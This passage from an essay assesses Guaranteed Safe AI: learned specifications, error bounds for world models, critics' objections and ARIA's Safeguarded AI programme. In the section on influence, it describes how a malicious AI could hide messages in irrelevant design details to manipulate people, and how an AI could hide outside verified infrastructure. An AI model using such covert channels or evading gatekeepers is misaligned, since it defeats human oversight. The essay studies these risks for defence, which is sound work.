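The paper proves that a sufficiently low average error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, some realistic distributions of training data still allow high regret. Similar problems remain when developers penalise the system for moving too far from an earlier policy, as they commonly do when training language models on human feedback. A good test score is therefore not enough to make a learned specification trustworthy. The verifier could correctly prove that policy C satisfies such a specification.

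A more careful approach is to keep every reward function that fits the data instead of picking one, much as the world model keeps every distribution its builders consider possible. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the option with the smallest worst-case loss over the set. Suppose two reward functions fit the data. One option is worth 10 under the first and 0 under the second, another is worth 0 and 10, and a third is worth 6 under both. Maximising an arbitrarily chosen reward function could lose 10 compared with the best option, while the third option loses at most 4.

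Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest guaranteed loss the "uninformativeness" of the data. If a loss of 4 is more than people can accept, the problem has no robust solution without more data. This is useful for certification because it measures how much loss the ambiguity could cause.

If several measures of harm fit the data, the verifier can be cautious and use the highest harm that any of them assigns to a policy. This estimate never understates the true harm if the true measure is one of them. When data is scarce, many measures fit, and the verifier may have to reject every useful policy. More data can rule out some of the measures and allow the verifier to accept ordinary policies.

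In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study how to shrink the set of possible reward functions using several imperfect demonstrators. The method takes a stated limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the best possible performance, and keeps only the reward functions under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. A new demonstrator can remove reward functions from the set but never add any. If the demonstrations cover enough different behaviour, no demonstrator needs to be close to optimal.

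Some ambiguity remains no matter how much data there is. A reward function that gives every action the same score always stays in the set, because all behavior is optimal under it. The declared limits also have to be right. If a demonstrator falls short of optimal by 0.10 but the declared limit is 0.05, the method throws out the true reward function.

Another way to reduce ambiguity is to watch the same person in different environments. In the slippery grid example, also watching the person on a dry floor would tell the two reward functions apart. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) gives an algorithm for choosing the environments. It first goes through each one in turn, then picks the one likely to reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. In the paper's experiments, the algorithm needed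 up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods to learn a reward that transferred equally well.

Their main proof assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the expert behaves optimally apart from a known amount of randomness. If the expert does worse than assumed, the guarantee includes an extra error proportional to the shortfall. This extra error is fairly mild, but the guarantee still requires some knowledge of how people behave. Methods that keep a set of possible rewards make ambiguity measurable, but they don't protect against a model of the person that is wrong enough to exclude the true reward.

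### Paralysis and influence over people's minds

A commenter on Skalse's announcement doubted that any safety specification could be both achievable and sufficient. An AI that has to act conservatively across many possible specifications may do nothing, like policy B. It may also lock the world into whatever path counts as least harmful, which may not be a good path because the specifications describe only safety, not everything people want.

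A researcher developing the agenda replied that it would most likely fail by doing nothing, but that some ambitious tasks could avoid this. The researcher's example was building robots that install solar panels without hurting animals or irreversibly affecting existing structures, and that talk to people only through a highly structured script.

To prevent lock-in, the researcher proposed comparing the future in which the AI brings about its goal with the futures in which the goal happens to come about anyway. Penalizing the AI for differences between them would give it a reason not to control more than the goal required. The commenter answered that people also want many things the specification leaves out, and that the penalty could discourage the AI from securing them. As a fallback, the researcher suggested giving the AI goals that expire after a certain time, but the commenter pointed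 out that this might leave no guarantee about what happens later.

Safe influence over people's minds is harder to specify. The commenter asked what specification would let an AI radically change someone's ideas but not drive them insane. A specification that blocked all influence would make a conversational AI useless, and separating good influence from bad seems to require much of a full account of human values.

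The researcher largely conceded this point for very capable general-purpose chatbots, and thought that making them safe would require solving value alignment first. Until then, the researcher argued, such systems should affect people's minds only by achieving goals agreed in advance. AI could still produce enormous economic growth under this restriction, in the researcher's view, because people could agree on specifications for particular narrow uses.

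The commenter objected that a malicious system could still manipulate people indirectly, for example by hiding messages in irrelevant details of an engineering design that satisfies the specification. The researcher suggested training methods that penalise unnecessary complexity and wanted to fund an experiment on them. The commenter replied that such an experiment could show only that nobody had yet found a problem, which is weaker than a guarantee.

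*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests a stricter defence, which is to require a proof that the proposed solution is the only correct one. The AI can then either give that answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. Where requiring a unique solution is too demanding, the verifier could limit how much information the choice carries. If 1,024 designs were acceptable, for example, picking one could convey 10 bits. This defence would work best for tasks with precise requirements. It limits only the hidden message, so an approved design could still affect people in ways that nobody specified.

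The same reply accepts that GS AI is not a promising route to safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for a formal specification of safety. It recommends the approach for systems such as electrical grids and supply chains, and argues that many narrow applications could together cover a wide range of uses. I find this a convincing answer to the claim that every useful specification is as hard as full value alignment. But it leaves out general-purpose assistants, which are among the systems people most want to make safe. Each narrow application would also need its own specification, and systems that are acceptable separately could still cause harm together.

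### Does every approach need a specification?

Dalrymple and colleagues defend the framework by arguing that most approaches to AI safety need a specification in some form. This is clearly true of training on human feedback, where the learned reward model serves as the specification and has the same gaps. Writing the specification down at least allows outsiders to inspect and debate it.

The argument is weaker for testing. A tester can recognise a harmful result that nobody had thought to define, but a verifier can only check whether a system meets the definition it was given. Companies can also correct an informal standard after a failure, though this helps little if the first failure is a catastrophe. Needing some standard of safety doesn't mean that people can write one precisely enough for a proof.

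GS AI can use human judgement in this way too. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* suggests using narrow AI systems to look for surprising consequences of a draft specification and show them to people. In the example above, such a tool might find policy C and show it to people, who would reject it and repair the proxy. The remaining danger is that the tool misses a gap that a more capable AI later finds.

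## Can a world model be accurate enough for the proof to hold in the real world?

Even with a perfect specification, the verifier only proves that a policy is safe in the world model. A commenter on Skalse's announcement asked what such a guarantee is worth if nobody knows what happens when the real world deviates from the model.

### How errors in the model add up

Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets the specification in the model for n steps will meet it in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. For 1,000 steps, this bound is about 0.37 if ε is 0.001 and about 0.999 if ε is 0.000001.

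A controller that acts ten times a second takes 1,000 steps in under two minutes and 864,000 in a day. Even with an error rate of one in a million per step, the bound for a full day is only 0.42. The bound is pessimistic because it counts every model error as a violation of the specification, and many errors would do no harm.

Any risk that the specification permits is added to the risk from model error. The delivery robot from earlier had a worst-case collision risk of 0.039 over ten crossings and a limit of 0.05. If its model is wrong with probability at most 0.001 per crossing, the total risk could reach 0.049, which is still acceptable. At 0.002 per crossing, it could reach 0.059, which is over the limit, so the robot should not go out.

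Engineers have to estimate ε from evidence about the world, because the proof cannot establish it. The obvious method is to compare the model's predictions with what happens. To conclude with 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a million, they would need about three million independent steps without an error. They would also have to assume that future conditions resemble those steps, the same assumption that makes safety testing unreliable. Checking the model still has some advantage over testing the AI directly, since people can compare a model of traffic or of a power grid with ordinary data before any dangerous system is running.

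### Why a capable planner makes the error rate worse

The bound treats ε as a fixed number, but the error rate depends on what the AI chooses to do. Suppose a planner compares a million delivery plans. The world model is right about all but 1,000 of them, which cross a frozen pond that the model wrongly classifies as solid ground. Checking plans at random would give an error rate of 0.001. But if the pond is the quickest way across town, a planner that picks the fastest approved plan will always choose one of those 1,000, so the model will be wrong about the plan the robot carries out.

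This is another case of Goodhart's law, except that the error is in the world model instead of in the measure of harm. It happens whenever the planner is good enough to find a plan that exploits the error, even if there is no bad intent.

The bound therefore protects people only if ε holds for every policy the verifier might approve, not just on average over ordinary behaviour. There are so many possible policies that sampling can hardly establish more than an average. The framework's best defence is for the model to allow a wide range of probabilities wherever knowledge is limited. If the model had allowed any probability from 0 to 1 that the ice breaks, the worst case would have ruled out the pond. This defence depends on the builders recognising what they don't know, and it fails if they, or the learning algorithm that produced the model, set a narrow range that excludes the true probability.

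### What nondeterminism does for models of people

People are the hardest part of most environments to predict. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would amount to an artificial general intelligence, which is partly why they prefer to treat people as nondeterministic.

This avoids the problem with inverse reinforcement learning, which needs a behavioural model to infer preferences from behaviour. A world model only has to cover what people might do, whatever their reasons. If the set includes everything a person could do, no mistake about their rationality or patience can invalidate the proof.

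A model that allows for many possible movements makes the robot cautious. Suppose a robot needs one second and one metre to stop, and the model allows a pedestrian to run at three metres per second in any direction. The robot can then move at full speed only when nobody is within four metres. This is fine on an empty pavement, but on a busy one the robot would hardly move. The builders could shrink the set of allowed movements by assuming that pedestrians don't run at robots, but that is again a claim about human psychology.

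A limit on running speed is easy to defend, but there is no comparable limit on how people might respond to advice. If the model of a chatbot's users allows every response to every message, it includes users who do something terrible after reading a recipe, so the chatbot's only safe policy is to say nothing. Nondeterminism therefore works best where physical limits keep the set of behaviours small. It also doesn't help with a specification that depends on what people want, because finding that out still requires some link between behaviour and preferences.

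### Proofs about software and proofs about the world

In August 2024 the critic Andrew Dickson set out five limitations of formal verification for AI safety. The main one was that proofs apply to systems of symbols, so at best they can give guarantees about rough approximations of physical behaviour over short periods. His example was the lander that put the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Engineers formally verified that its software would not fail because of internal bugs, but they proved nothing about the landing itself or about what would happen if a transistor failed.

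About half of all Mars missions have failed, and one analysis attributes about 20% of the failure risk to software. On those figures, perfect software would reduce the failure rate from about 50% to about 40%. Similarly, developers of self-driving cars use formal methods on parts of the system, but no car comes with a proof that it will not crash.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used software-testing library Hypothesis, makes a related complaint in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He supports formal verification as one approach among several, but he thinks the 2024 framework only moves the problem, because its advocates still have to convince people that the world model matches the world. He would rather they spent the time on threat modelling, which means asking directly what could go wrong and why it would or wouldn't be a problem. He also considers the weights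 of even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, far too large for verification tools. This second objection is weaker against a framework that lets the verifier check an AI's output instead of the network.

Both critics use the example of DNA synthesis. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, two of the 2024 paper's core authors, had earlier proposed synthesis machines with provable safety properties. Hatfield-Dodds takes this to mean proving that a sequence is safe for humans, and says it would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dickson compares the task with the state of the art in 2022, a simulation covering 20 minutes of a single minimal cell's activity. A human body has an estimated 36 trillion cells, and a virus may take years to cause harm.

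One defender of the approach replied that the critics were attacking a much stronger claim than the one made, which was that a machine could provably refuse to make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of forbidden sequences only requires comparing strings of letters, so a proof about that check needs no model of the human body. The check would stop someone from ordering smallpox if smallpox is on the list, but not a new pathogen that nobody has listed. Dalrymple and colleagues also suggest a more ambitious specification for medical research, which would limit how harmful newly identified molecules can be, and the critics' objection applies in full to that proposal.

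Dickson's next limitation is that even a perfect model of the body would be useless without measurements of a particular body to start from. In 2024, scientists at Google finished mapping about a millionth of a human brain, which took 1.4 petabytes of data. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge the problem in a footnote and propose to infer the starting conditions from observations, with conservative allowances for uncertainty. This is reasonable, but wide allowances again make a robot too cautious to leave home.

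He also asks how anyone would know that the machine they are using is the one the proof describes. It might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden backdoor, and a customer who uses a chatbot over the internet cannot inspect the hardware. Any guarantee would therefore need continuous physical inspection, which AI companies may not accept. Proof checkers don't help with this, because they only check whether the proof is valid, not whether it describes the actual machine.

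### Which replies meet the objection

Omohundro agreed with most of Dickson's points but not his conclusion. His best argument is that engineers can design systems to be verifiable. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it will stop, but this rarely matters in practice because engineers only need to verify the programs they choose to build. He wants to design infrastructure the same way, so that software has no security holes and hardware doesn't leak secrets.

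He also expected AI systems to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and that year's machine-written proofs have shown that he was right. But Dickson had already accepted that AI would help with proofs. He doubted whether it would help with modelling and specification before superintelligence arrived, by which point he thought it would be too late.

Omohundro's other argument, that physicists already know the laws governing everyday life, is weaker. Another participant in the discussion replied that nobody could use quantum field theory alone to work out in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers rely on measurements at the scale they care about, and those measurements contain errors that a proof cannot remove.

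The design argument is convincing for a system that has to withstand attack, but less so for one that must not harm others, as a programmer in the same discussion explained. Developers can prove that their own software will never overflow a buffer, but to prove that it will never send a harmless-looking series of messages that triggers an unknown bug in somebody else's database server, they would need a model of every server it might reach. Rebuilding all those servers with proofs would solve this, but Omohundro himself expected the transition to be very hard and thought that an AI hiding outside the verified infrastructure could be a huge problem.

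In a shorter reply to the commenter on his announcement, Skalse wrote that guarantees don't require an entirely accurate world model, and pointed to cryptography and the formal verification of aircraft controllers. He also suggested monitoring the AI's surroundings while it runs. He expected building the model to be hard, but no harder than the problems in other lines of alignment research, such as interpretability.

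The comparison is good, but both examples are unusually favourable. A cryptographic proof covers every strategy available to an attacker with limited computing power, however clever, which is the kind of guarantee needed for a capable planner. But it covers only a narrow channel, and attackers can go around it, for example by measuring a chip's power consumption. Aircraft controllers work in an environment that engineers have studied for a century, and where no adversary is looking for mistakes in their equations. An AI that acts among people has neither advantage. Monitoring helps if the model goes wrong gradually, but much less if harm is the first sign of an error.

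Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that sufficiently accurate world models must be possible, because an AI can pose a serious danger only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably. This shows that good predictions can exist, perhaps inside a network that nobody can read, but not that people can build a model they can audit. Verification is also harder than attack, because an attacker needs to predict the results of one plan, while a verifier needs a bound that holds for every plan it approves.

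The other argument is that every strategy for safe AI relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model merely makes them explicit. This is true, and a fair answer to anyone who thinks testing avoids such assumptions. But the argument doesn't give a value for ε, and without one a guarantee can look more certain than it is.

Together, the replies answer the objection for software, hardware and machines in controlled environments, but not for open-ended action among people, where nobody has yet shown how to get a small ε that holds for every approved policy.

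Hatfield-Dodds also expects that if developers replace general AI with verified, AI-written software, it will lose to machine learning at the tasks machine learning does best. The framework can partly avoid this by keeping the neural network and checking its proposals, but a verifier that rejects many useful plans also makes the system less competitive. He doesn't think AI can safely remain a mere tool either, because someone will ask it for the best action, connect the answer to a robot and repeat the process in a loop. A verifier protects against this only if the person running the loop keeps using the verifier.

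### From gatekeepers to cybersecurity

Dalrymple designed Safeguarded AI, a £59 million British programme, to help with that last problem as well as the technical ones. Under its original thesis of early 2024, the programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. Success was supposed to build a consensus that powerful AI should run only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's actions before they take effect.

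The programme had three parts: tools for writing models and proofs, machine learning, and applications such as energy networks and clinical trials. According to ARIA's (2025) call for proposals, the machine-learning part was to turn frontier AI into a general-purpose workflow for all this. One non-profit organisation would receive £18 million to do it.

ARIA cancelled that award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that many of the abilities the programme needed would soon arrive by default, and that he would probably not have selected any team. When ARIA's chief technology officer suggested stopping immediately, Dalrymple quickly agreed.

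ARIA then dropped a planned second phase of application projects on physical systems, according to the programme's overview, *Safeguarded AI*, though the first-phase projects will run to completion. ARIA had planned to demonstrate a way of offering AI that was much less risky than an open-ended chat service. A safer way to offer AI does less good if people can get high-risk AI elsewhere. ARIA had hoped that high-risk AI might not become openly available, but it now considers that hypothesis false.

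Dalrymple has since become a technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the start, has replaced him as director. In the new thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann confirms that the £18 million has gone to the tools. She also writes that timely international consensus on a gatekeeper has become less likely, so the programme will concentrate on making society more resilient.

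None of these reasons involves a failed attempt to model the physical world, so the changes are only weak evidence about whether accurate world models are possible. But they cancel what would have been one of the better tests of that question, and they make it less likely that a successful demonstration will persuade the world to put its most powerful systems behind verifiers.

The tools retain much of the 2024 framework. Ammann still wants a common language for world models that handles both probabilities and nondeterminism, and specifications that can limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists an active project on certifying AI agents "in the world", led by Skalse's former supervisor, Alessandro Abate. Cybersecurity comes first among the possible applications, but energy grids and supply chains remain on the list.

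ARIA's call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2026), limits its claims to "pure cyber", meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. This choice makes sense given the modelling problem, because engineers can in principle describe everything such an attack could do. It also has a precedent in HACMS, an American military research programme whose verified software withstood expert attackers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter.

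Even this small world is hard to model. ARIA notes that the documents describing how a processor behaves often run to hundreds of pages of ambiguous prose. Its definition of pure cyber leaves out phishing, misconfigured systems, compromised suppliers and physical leaks from hardware. ARIA estimates that pure cyber accounts for 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks, so most of the damage comes from outside the model.

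ARIA accepts that specifications may be incomplete and that assumptions may fail in use. Ammann admits the same in an open letter, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026), where she calls getting the specification and assumptions right "genuinely hard". This is close to what the critics had said. ARIA is also paying an independent red team to attack whatever the other teams have proved secure. This is a sensible way to get evidence about ε, since skilled attackers look for the cases that random testing misses.

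The projects will provide less evidence about guaranteed safe AI itself. A firewall that has been proven correct may protect a power station from an AI-driven attack, but it guarantees nothing about how any AI behaves. Work on containing AI agents is closer to guaranteed safe AI, because it could limit what an agent can reach even if nobody can predict what it will try.

ARIA has funded eight cybersecurity projects, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. Teams were due to start on 1 September 2026 and work in eight-week cycles, with six weeks of building and proving, one week of attacks by the red team, and one week to review the results and choose a new target. On that schedule, the first attacks would have been in October. As of early December, ARIA had reported no results on its programme pages and was still inviting applications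 from more teams on its *Safeguarded AI* funding page.
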